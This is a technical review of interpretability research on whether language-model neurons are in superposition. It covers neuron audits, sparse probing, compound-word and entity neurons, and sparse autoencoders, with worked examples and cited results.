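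The troublesome case is a neuron that adds two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron has only one output vector, so this can happen only if that vector carries both concepts. Some forms of superposition need such vectors. For example, a neuron might help compute features A and B, each with a different group of other neurons. Its output vector would then contain part of A's direction and part of B's, and the other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. If most neurons worked this way, the rate should be far above 1%.

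However, the figure covers only what the J-lens can read. Because the lens reports tokens, it misses anything in the vector that doesn't correspond to a token, as well as a second concept much weaker than the first. In a comment on Anthropic's J-lens paper, Viswanath quotes its estimate that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the overall activity in Claude's internal processing. He then split the vectors for various concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest, and added each part to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model never named a concept from the unreadable part, but that part still made the concept's token far more likely. This informal experiment used the residual stream, not neurons' output vectors, but it suggests that a vector can have effects the lens doesn't reveal.

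### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, but the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model might arrive at "John" through neurons for the New Testament, authors and men's names, and could still produce the answer from the others if one were switched off. The model would be composing the answer from several concepts, and the possibility of such composition was also the weak point in Gurnee and colleagues' argument from the number of people GPT-3 knows about.

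They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it easier to add up what several neurons contribute to a fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. So the selected neurons have the effects one would expect from reading them. The gap in detection is consistent with information about harmful text being spread over more neurons than those selected, although the trained classifiers also had the advantage of labels. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing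 Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, accept that single neurons often encode several concepts, but still build their features from neurons, in groups.

### Thresholds and the meaning of "one"

Cammarata says his percentages depend on where he sets thresholds, and he advises against relying on a single score. The weaker the activations he counts, the more uses a neuron has. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people around him, and one for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. He thinks weak activations mostly add related things, and that some apparently unrelated ones result from faults in the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool didn't show this because it used only earlier text. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from small samples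 that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

Whether researchers study a neuron's inputs or its outputs, someone has to decide what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. One reader could call the two unrelated, while another could connect them because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", or because eastern Colorado has a lot of tornadoes. Output-based methods reduce this problem, since "adds the token John" leaves less room for interpretation than a list of passages, but they don't remove it. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

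Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) avoid a threshold by scoring a neuron on how far its whole distribution of activations differs from one concept to another, counting weak activations as well as strong ones. But the score is based on what activates a neuron, so it doesn't show whether the weak activations matter to the output.

The experiment of Tigges and colleagues does test that, but it measures average loss, which is insensitive to rare features. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and a feature is present on one token in 100,000. If losing the feature raises the loss on that token by 1, the average rises by 0.00001. The model could lose 5,800 such features before its average loss rose by 2.9%. Rare features are the ones that superposition is supposed to pack together, so a test for them would have to measure loss on the tokens where they occur.

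Weak activations could also mean something different from strong ones. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If neurons' output vectors behave like this, studying a neuron at full strength won't reveal what it does at a tenth of that strength. However, Hewitt trained his vectors to produce this behaviour, so they show only that a model can respond in this way.

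### Superposition among readable neurons

A layer can pass these tests and still be in superposition. If each neuron in a 1,000-neuron layer had one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side, counting sides would give 2,000 clean sides and no polysemantic ones. Yet the layer would represent 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with each neuron encoding two features as h = f1 − f2. A neuron fits this pattern only if both its sides are strong and have unrelated jobs. The "John" neuron doesn't fit, because its gate opens on only one side.

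Superposition is also possible when neurons have one dominant mode. If each neuron in a layer represented one common feature and one rare, unrelated feature, nearly all of its effect would come from the common one, and the layer would again have twice as many features as neurons. To rule this out, one would have to show that the rare features are related to the common ones, or that the model doesn't use them.

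The 2026 results count against a denser kind of superposition, in which each neuron carries many unrelated features at similar strength and each feature spreads over much of the layer. In such a model, very few neurons should have one main function, and removing 92% of the activations should badly hurt performance. This picture led many researchers to give up on neurons as units of analysis.

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream, and may even be evidence for it. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, each of which writes an output vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 vectors per dimension. If each vector has a clear meaning that stays roughly the same from layer to layer, and just 1% of them stand for distinct features that aren't combinations of others, then the stream has more features than dimensions. This doesn't yet demonstrate superposition,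 because many neurons surely duplicate one another and the concepts they write may be combinations of a smaller set. But it fits the expectation in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) that the residual stream has something like superposition and the neurons have none.

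## Probing for a named feature with a few neurons

Sparse probing starts from a feature, such as "this text is French", and looks for the neurons that carry it, whereas reading a neuron starts from the neuron and looks for its meaning. If one neuron is enough to detect the feature, the feature may have a dedicated neuron. If it takes several, the feature may be spread over neurons that also represent other features, as superposition predicts. In the founding study, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

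### How a sparse probe works

A researcher collects text, labels each token or passage for whether it has the feature, runs the model on the text and records the activations of every neuron in a layer. A linear probe gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. A dense probe can use the whole layer, while a k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for values of k from 256 down to 1 and compared their performance on held-out text.

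They scored the probes by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the feature, and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags. If a dataset has 200 French passages, and a probe flags 100 passages of which 90 are French, its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.45. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.6 here. F1 scores are hard to compare across features, because a probe that flags every example scores 0.67 when half of the examples have the feature but only 0.20 when 11% do.

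Choosing the neurons is the difficult step. A layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, which form over 33 million pairs and about 90 billion sets of three. The quickest method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and keeps the top k. Another method, adaptive thresholding, fits a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits and repeats. Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set, though it often reached their one-minute time limit before doing so.

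The quick ranking and the slow algorithm performed almost equally well. Both averaged an F1 of 0.83 with one neuron, and with eight the ranking averaged 0.89 and the algorithm 0.90. Eight neurons chosen at random scored 0.755. Much of the layer evidently carries some information about these features, so a fairly good score from several neurons is weak evidence that those neurons represent the feature.

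The choice of negative examples matters more than the algorithm. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to political text in general will also score well, because the only political examples are politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will score well, because few random tokens name anyone. To rule out both neurons, the researcher has to think in advance to include people who aren't politicians and political text that doesn't name a politician.

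Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score.

### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected that features describing a whole passage would get their own neurons. Such features help to predict almost every token, and the evidence for them builds up from many small clues, so even slight interference could do a lot of harm. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and probed for its language, programming language or source. An average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also checked the activations on every token.

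Some neurons were active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in US patent documents. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron was active on it only in Go code. One likely use of such neurons is to help later layers distinguish between a token's possible meanings.

Researchers tested whether the models use these neurons by setting each one to zero and measuring the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, switching off a French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. This is strong evidence that the model uses the neuron and that the neuron has no other common function. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the loss rose by only 0.2%. This result is harder to interpret because a larger model may have many other neurons that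 carry the same information.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) tracked a similar neuron, for German, through the training of a Pythia model. The neuron appeared early in training, at about the same time as the model's ability to predict many German three-token sequences. Switching the neuron off did little harm to those predictions at first, and the model came to depend on it only later. In the trained model, switching it off harmed the predictions through neurons later in the network that use its output. A probe would have found the neuron at both stages, so a good probe score doesn't show that a model relies on what the probe finds.

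It is very hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron is also active on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. A rare, unrelated use would not show up in random samples or in average loss. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several criteria for a single meaning, and that a neuron can pass one and fail another. The French neuron detects French reliably and has a specific effect on the output, but it may still be possible to split it into smaller parts.

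Even if these neurons are perfectly clean, other features in the same layer may be in superposition, as in the toy networks.

### Composed and divided features

When one neuron detects a feature badly but three together detect it well, superposition is only one possible explanation. Another is composition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with three dedicated neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A feature can also be a union of narrower ones, as when a model has no neuron for athletes but has one for each type of athlete.

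Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people has 100 soccer players, of whom 10 are living women. For living female soccer players, the soccer neuron has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. A probe that requires all three neurons to be active has an F1 of 1. Three superposed neurons could give the same scores if each also responded to other things that rarely occurred together. If the feature is instead a union, such as athletes divided equally into five types, the neuron for baseball players has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

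| Explanation | Best single neuron | Active together? | What else activates the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | High precision, low recall | Seldom | Little |
| Composition | High recall, low precision | Yes | Related things, such as male soccer players |
| Superposition | High recall, low precision | Yes | Unrelated things |

Checking whether the neurons are active together can therefore identify a union, but it cannot distinguish composition from superposition. To do that, researchers have to record each neuron on much more varied text and judge whether the other text that activates it is related to the feature. This judgment is subjective, which is the same problem that made counts of polysemantic neurons unreliable. First impressions of a neuron can also be wrong, as with the neurons for types of athlete, which turned out to be active on most words related to their sport, except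 for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to be about Canada.

If a model uses a neuron for "female", switching that neuron off should affect what the model does with every woman's name. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of ablation on neurons for people's gender, occupation and whether they were alive, using prompts that asked the model to classify people. Switching off single neurons had very little effect. The model may have worked out the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have compensated, so the test could not confirm that the model uses even the simple features in the soccer example.

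The number of neurons in a probe is also a poor measure of how widely a feature spreads. A probe restricted to a few neurons leaves out any that duplicate the ones it already has, so the feature may involve more neurons than the probe uses. The parts of a composed feature may be in different layers, so a probe on one layer will miss some of them. A probe that needs very many neurons may not have found the named feature. Sparse probes for false statements, for example, did poorly, and accuracy kept rising as probes used more neurons, until it reached 90% with about 1,024. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the larger probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

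Finding a single neuron that detects a feature is also unreliable evidence against superposition. In one experiment with two-word phrases, many single neurons detected a phrase almost perfectly in the probing dataset but responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in other text.

### Comparisons with dictionaries and dense probes

Sparse dictionaries, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn, can help check these results. Each unit of a dictionary is called a latent. If neurons mix features and a dictionary separates them, a single latent should detect a named feature better than a single neuron does.

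In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared latents with dense probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used the residual streams of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and chose the method for each task by its performance on held-out examples. With plenty of balanced training data, latents were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

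This result is disappointing for dictionaries, but it provides little evidence about superposition. A dense probe can outperform a dictionary because the feature is spread over many directions, because the dictionary has failed to learn it, or because many weak cues happen to correlate with the right answer. The study included no neuron probes, so it cannot show whether the dictionaries improved on neurons.

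Kantamneni and colleagues found some single latents that were more informative. One distinguished AI-written from human text fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) This latent was mostly active on punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it was not active on the phrase at all. It detected the English words rather than the idea, which a test in English alone could not have shown.

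Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, added the missing comparison with neurons. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. On the same 113 tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder latents in all nine model-transcoder pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best neuron averaged an AUC of 0.88 and the best latent 0.84. With 16 neurons or 16 latents, the averages were 0.93 and 0.91. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and chose the best layer for each task after seeing the test results, which inflates the scores for both neurons and latents.

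These results support the 2023 finding that single neurons can detect many broad features, and extend it to newer models. They are much less informative about rare features, the ones superposition should pack together. Where transcoders did better, the task consistently involved two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski added 1,500 more phrases. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron averaged an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight averaged 0.98 to 0.99. But the passage that most activated the best single neuron never contained the phrase, while the corresponding passage for transcoder latents contained it for 76% of phrases.

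Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a probe can do well even when the unit it uses doesn't represent the concept. That seems right, but their check would also reject a neuron in superposition, which can respond to a phrase but more strongly to something unrelated. The result is good evidence that these phrases have no neurons of their own, but several neurons may still represent them together.

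In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested probing on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on these activations, then probed for single features and for combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every dictionary, yet the average similarity between the dictionaries' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Several latents that each match a feature imperfectly can evidently detect it almost perfectly together, and there is no obvious reason why neurons would be different.

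The best number of latents to probe with depended on whether the feature was single or a combination. For single features, the correlation between a dictionary's probe score and its true quality fell from 0.70 with one latent to 0.49 with sixteen. For combinations, it rose from 0.48 to 0.87 over the same range. A researcher probing a real model doesn't know whether they have named a single feature or a combination, and this uncertainty also makes composition hard to rule out.

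Dictionaries don't remove this uncertainty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries may learn narrower, composed concepts because this lets them use fewer latents at a time. A large dictionary could therefore have a latent for living female soccer players even if the model had only the three simpler features. Shafran and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without naming the features first, and found that the resulting units were consistently active on text about a concept and inactive on neutral text. They say this suggests that a stable group of neurons underlies each concept. Such groups make it less likely that multi-neuron probes pick up only scattered correlations, but both composition and superposition would produce them.

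## Word pairs and multi-token words in the early layers

Neuron superposition is most likely where a layer has to detect far more things than it has neurons. Word pairs are an obvious candidate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Most of them never occur in real text, but the useful ones could still far outnumber the 8,192 neurons in a layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The meaning of "social security", for example, is hard to guess from "social" and "security". Models also have to recombine words that the tokenizer has split. Pythia's tokenizer splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it.

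### Why word pairs can share neurons

Word pairs also interfere with each other less than most features do. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features A and B. In alternating interference, only B is present, and the model has to avoid detecting A. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to detect A without registering it as twice as strong. The nonlinear functions in a transformer are much worse at removing simultaneous interference, because a medium activation and a high one then have to mean the same thing. Word pairs never interfere simultaneously because only one pair can end at a given token. For example, a token that completes "social security" cannot also complete "prime factors".

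A pair is also either present or absent, so a threshold can remove weak false signals without losing weak true ones. The many small clues that a text is in French may not leave such a clear gap between present and absent. Pairs are easy to compute, too. Suppose attention has copied information about the previous token to the current position, so that x is 1 if the previous token is "social" and y is 1 if the current one is "security". A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for everything else.

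### Twenty-one compound words

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common two-word sequences in a large test corpus and removed those in which one word made the other easy to predict. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "social security", "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure". For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word followed by the second word. A neuron that detects only "security" does badly on this dataset because it also activates on "national security".

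Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but they also responded to many other kinds of phrase on a wider range of text. One of them is in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, which is the second layer (numbering starts at 0) and the first in Pythia whose neurons can respond to a previous token. It was active on "prime factors" and on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". These inputs have no word or meaning in common, so word detection doesn't explain the neuron's activations.

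For "social security", they then took three neurons from the same layer. Each was more active on the pair than on most phrases with only one of the two words, but some unrelated text activated it even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated the pair almost completely from every other combination of tokens in their data. They give examples for all 21 pairs from layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model.

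To see why adding neurons helps so much, suppose there are a million word pairs and each neuron is active on a random 1% of them.

| Neurons that must all be active | Pairs that remain confusable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | about 1 |

In a layer of 8,192 neurons, each word pair would activate about 82, so later layers could add up many more than three neurons and get a wider margin. The calculation assumes that the neurons' other triggers are independent. If all three neurons were active on most phrases that start with "social", their sum would not rule out "social media".

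Real models may well use more than three neurons per pair. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a few neurons usually stood out for each pair, but each of the 50 best neurons detected the pair fairly well. As Gurnee and colleagues let their probes use more neurons, the probes' error fell steadily and then abruptly stopped falling. They tentatively suggest that the stopping point indicates how many neurons the model uses.

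They believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. It is a good example because unrelated phrases share neurons, and a small group of neurons together distinguishes one phrase from the others. But it covers only 21 phrases, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons, so it doesn't show that features outnumber neurons. For that claim, they rely on how many phrases, names and facts a model must respond to. Because the evidence comes from reading activations, it also doesn't establish that later layers use these particular sums.

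### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition that doesn't depend on choosing phrases. Before a Pythia neuron applies its nonlinear function, it takes the dot product of its input with a vector of weights and adds a constant, the bias. The researchers predicted that neurons involved in superposition would have large weights and strongly negative biases.

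The prediction comes from an idealised case. Suppose that n features, of which exactly one is present at a time, have to fit into two dimensions. Place their vectors at equal angles around a circle of radius α. To read feature j, take the dot product of the activation with j's own vector, add a bias b and apply ReLU. If feature i is present, the result before the ReLU is

α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b.

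This should be 1 when i = j, and 0 or less otherwise. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to exclude, so the two conditions are α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Solving them gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

| Features in two dimensions | Length of each vector (α) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

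Four features form two opposed pairs and need no bias. With 100 features, neighbouring vectors are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a feature's own reading is only about 0.2% higher than its neighbour's. The readout has to magnify that difference with large weights and then subtract nearly everything else.

For every neuron in all seven Pythia models, the researchers multiplied the length of the weight vector by the bias. This product was strikingly different in the early layers than in the rest, in the direction they had predicted. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than later ones.

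Large weights and negative biases are only suggestive evidence of superposition. The idealised case has one readout for every feature, so it describes features packed into the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues only expect the same pattern when features outnumber neurons, and they accept that something else could have produced it. For example, a neuron that detects a single pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1) has a negative bias, and it also needs large weights if x and y are faint in the residual stream. A layer with a separate neuron for every pair could therefore have the same pattern. The weights may be evidence only that early layers detect rare combinations, not that those combinations share neurons.

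### Athletes and their sports

Names pose the same problem as word pairs, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines that Michael Jordan played basketball. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gets from about 1,500 athletes' names to their sports. They traced the lookup to the MLPs in layers 2 to 6. A model made of just these five MLPs, given the two parts of a name, produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of two-token names.

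The Google DeepMind team first tested a simple hypothesis, similar to the account of compound words, that each neuron detects several full names directly from their tokens and that several neurons together identify each athlete. Results in the team's third post contradict this. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance, so the layers build on each other's results. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact, whereas a neuron that simply detected his name should help with all of them.

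The remaining test measured where the two parts of a name are combined. It took a neuron's average activation on "Michael Jordan", subtracted its averages on other Michaels and on other Jordans, and added back its average on names with neither part. The result is zero if the neuron just adds up separate contributions from "Michael" and "Jordan", and positive if it responds specially to the combination. Comparing this number before and after each neuron's own nonlinear function showed that the typical neuron with a direct effect on the answer produced only about 23% of the special response itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

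One neuron in layer 5 was still a decent detector of baseball players. When the researchers replaced its activation with its average value, the model's loss on those players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader suggested that the goalkeeping example is less odd than it looks, because the neuron also suppresses American football, which has no goalkeepers.

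The work on athletes is good evidence that the lookup is distributed over many neurons and several layers. It doesn't show superposition, because the five MLPs together have about 51,000 neurons, enough in principle for more than thirty per athlete. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though they expect the model to have learned more than 50,000 facts overall.

Their second hypothesis also raises a doubt about the compound-word result. They proposed that the first of these MLPs scramble each name into a vector nearly unrelated to those of similar names, and that later ones attach the facts. A strict version of this failed, because a linear probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose gradually from layer to layer rather than suddenly. But they also remark that an MLP with random weights should do the scrambling fairly well. If so, an untrained layer might also contain a few neurons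 whose sum isolates "social security", especially since there are about 90 billion sets of three neurons to choose from. Repeating the compound-word experiment on an untrained model would show how much of the result comes from training.

### Reassembling split words

Several studies show that early layers turn the pieces of a word into one representation at its last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the residual stream of two Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole, although a linear probe can fail even when the information is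 still there.

Feucht and colleagues then used this erasure to list the sequences that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. These made up less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Even if every sequence were a separate feature, there would be fewer features than the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream.

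In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word. They fed that vector back into Llama 2 7B as if it were an ordinary input token and asked the model to repeat the word. This worked for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77% when success with a vector from any layer counted.

Kaplan and colleagues also traced the words to the MLPs. They split the names of countries into two tokens and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. When they removed the few MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number at random, so the model uses these outputs. They think that several vectors combine to form each word, and that a word may be stored in more than one layer. Such a representation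 is distributed, but the vectors could stand for properties that many words share, which would make it compositional.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the MLPs. They split words that normally have their own token and measured how closely the result resembled the intact word. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". These pairs differ only in the first piece, and copying the output of layer 1's attention from "poor" into "error" moved the result 53% of the way to a good reconstruction of "poor". When only the second piece differed, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

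Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, mostly within the first 6–30% of the layers. This range agrees well with the quarter of the network identified from the weights. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 paper, describes a similar early assembly of split words in other languages, Arabic in particular. But Busigin and Pinter treated each MLP as a whole, so their results would have been the same if every word had its own neuron. Their Llama 2 experiment used 8,933 words, and the model has 11,008 neurons per layer, enough for one per word.

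### Single neurons for famous names

Some names seem to have their own neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were strongly and consistently active on different prompts about the same entity, such as a person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut their measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

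Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test. Yona and colleagues also replaced the entity in a question with a placeholder and activated the entity's neuron there. On questions the model could normally answer, this put a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the other models they tested.

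These neurons show that a model can represent a famous name without spreading it over many neurons. This is consistent with the theory of superposition, which predicts that common and important features get their own neurons and rare ones share. The experiments don't settle what else activates an Obama neuron. Among the 130 people and places in the list, the only entities that share a neuron are related, namely Japan with the Empire of Japan and Troy with Helen of Troy. But if these entities were assigned at random to the about 114,000 neurons in the first six layers, the expected number of shared pairs would be only 0.07, so the lack of unrelated pairs is almost no evidence about how the neurons respond to thousands of less famous names.

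### The early layers in the 2026 neuron studies

Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of two-word phrases supports the older result. Small groups of neurons could detect the phrases, but no phrase seemed to have its own neuron. The test used 1,500 phrases, many more than the original 21 but still fewer than the number of neurons in a layer.

The studies that found neurons to be clean mostly summarised whole models. Cammarata found that about 90% of neuron sides have one main job, but notes that this share varies with depth. If his audits covered all depths evenly and all the exceptions were in the first quarter of the layers, they would make up 40% of the neuron sides there, and the other 60% would still have one main job.

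The conflict may come partly from how a neuron's main function is defined. For the neuron that is active on "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on one German word fragment, so it would just meet an 80% threshold for having a single concept. Its response to "prime factors" would count as a weak activation, which is the kind a code spread over several neurons would use.

The experiment in which Tigges and colleagues switched off weak activations doesn't rule out such a code either. On each token, they kept the 320 most active neurons in a layer, so a neuron could be kept on "social security" even if other text activated it far more. In the illustration with a million pairs, each pair activates only about 82 neurons, so all of them could be kept.

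If Cammarata's alternative is right and a neuron spreads from one concept to related ones, a chain of related inputs should connect "Schönhe" to "prime factors", and it should be visible as the neuron develops. Researchers could check this because Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many stages of training.

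## Recovering more features than dimensions with sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionaries can give a list of features long enough to compare with the number of dimensions, because researchers learn the dictionaries from unlabelled activations without naming any feature in advance. Neither reading neurons nor probing for named features gives a list that long.

The researcher chooses the number of directions in the dictionary before training. Someone who asks for 100,000 directions in a 500-dimensional space will get 100,000, whatever the model represents. A wide dictionary is therefore not evidence of superposition by itself, and whether it supports superposition depends on what the directions represent.

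### Training a sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer whose units are the latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this as follows:

1. They ran a language model over text and saved one layer's activation vector x for 8 billion tokens.
2. An encoder computes the activations of all the latents: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). The matrix W has one row of weights for each latent, and b and c are vectors of constants.
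3. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the latents' directions: x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …
4. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …).

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and so keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Each direction d_i has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

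There are other ways to enforce sparsity. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), kept only the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so they could choose the number of active latents directly. The dictionaries in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection give each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays at zero.

The layer that stores two rare features in a single number, h = f1 − f2, shows why the dictionary has to be wider than the layer. A dictionary with one latent can reconstruct only one of the features, because the output of ReLU is never negative. Two latents that point in opposite directions reconstruct h perfectly, and each matches one feature. But the same two latents would also perfectly reconstruct a number that stores one feature with positive and negative values, such as how favourable a review is. The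 dictionary looks the same in both cases, although only the first is superposition.

In general, m numbers can't determine more than m unknowns, so recovery is possible only because most of the unknowns are zero. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each vector can work with a width nearly proportional to that number. For 100 active features, ignoring constants, the linear map needs about 10,000 dimensions, while the sparse methods need a few hundred.

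A sparse autoencoder is weaker than such a search because its encoder makes only one pass. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since an exhaustive search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so a later layer could plausibly access the features it finds.

### Word senses in word vectors

Before researchers used this approach on transformers, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied it to word vectors in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Word vectors represent each word by one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it, so "tie" has the same vector whether it means a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argued that this vector is approximately the sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had, each weighted by how often that sense occurs.

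They tested this with made-up ambiguous words. They replaced both words of each randomly chosen pair with a single new token throughout the text, trained a vector for that token, and compared the vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, a standard kind of word vector, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averaged 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs. It was still 0.77 when they had merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

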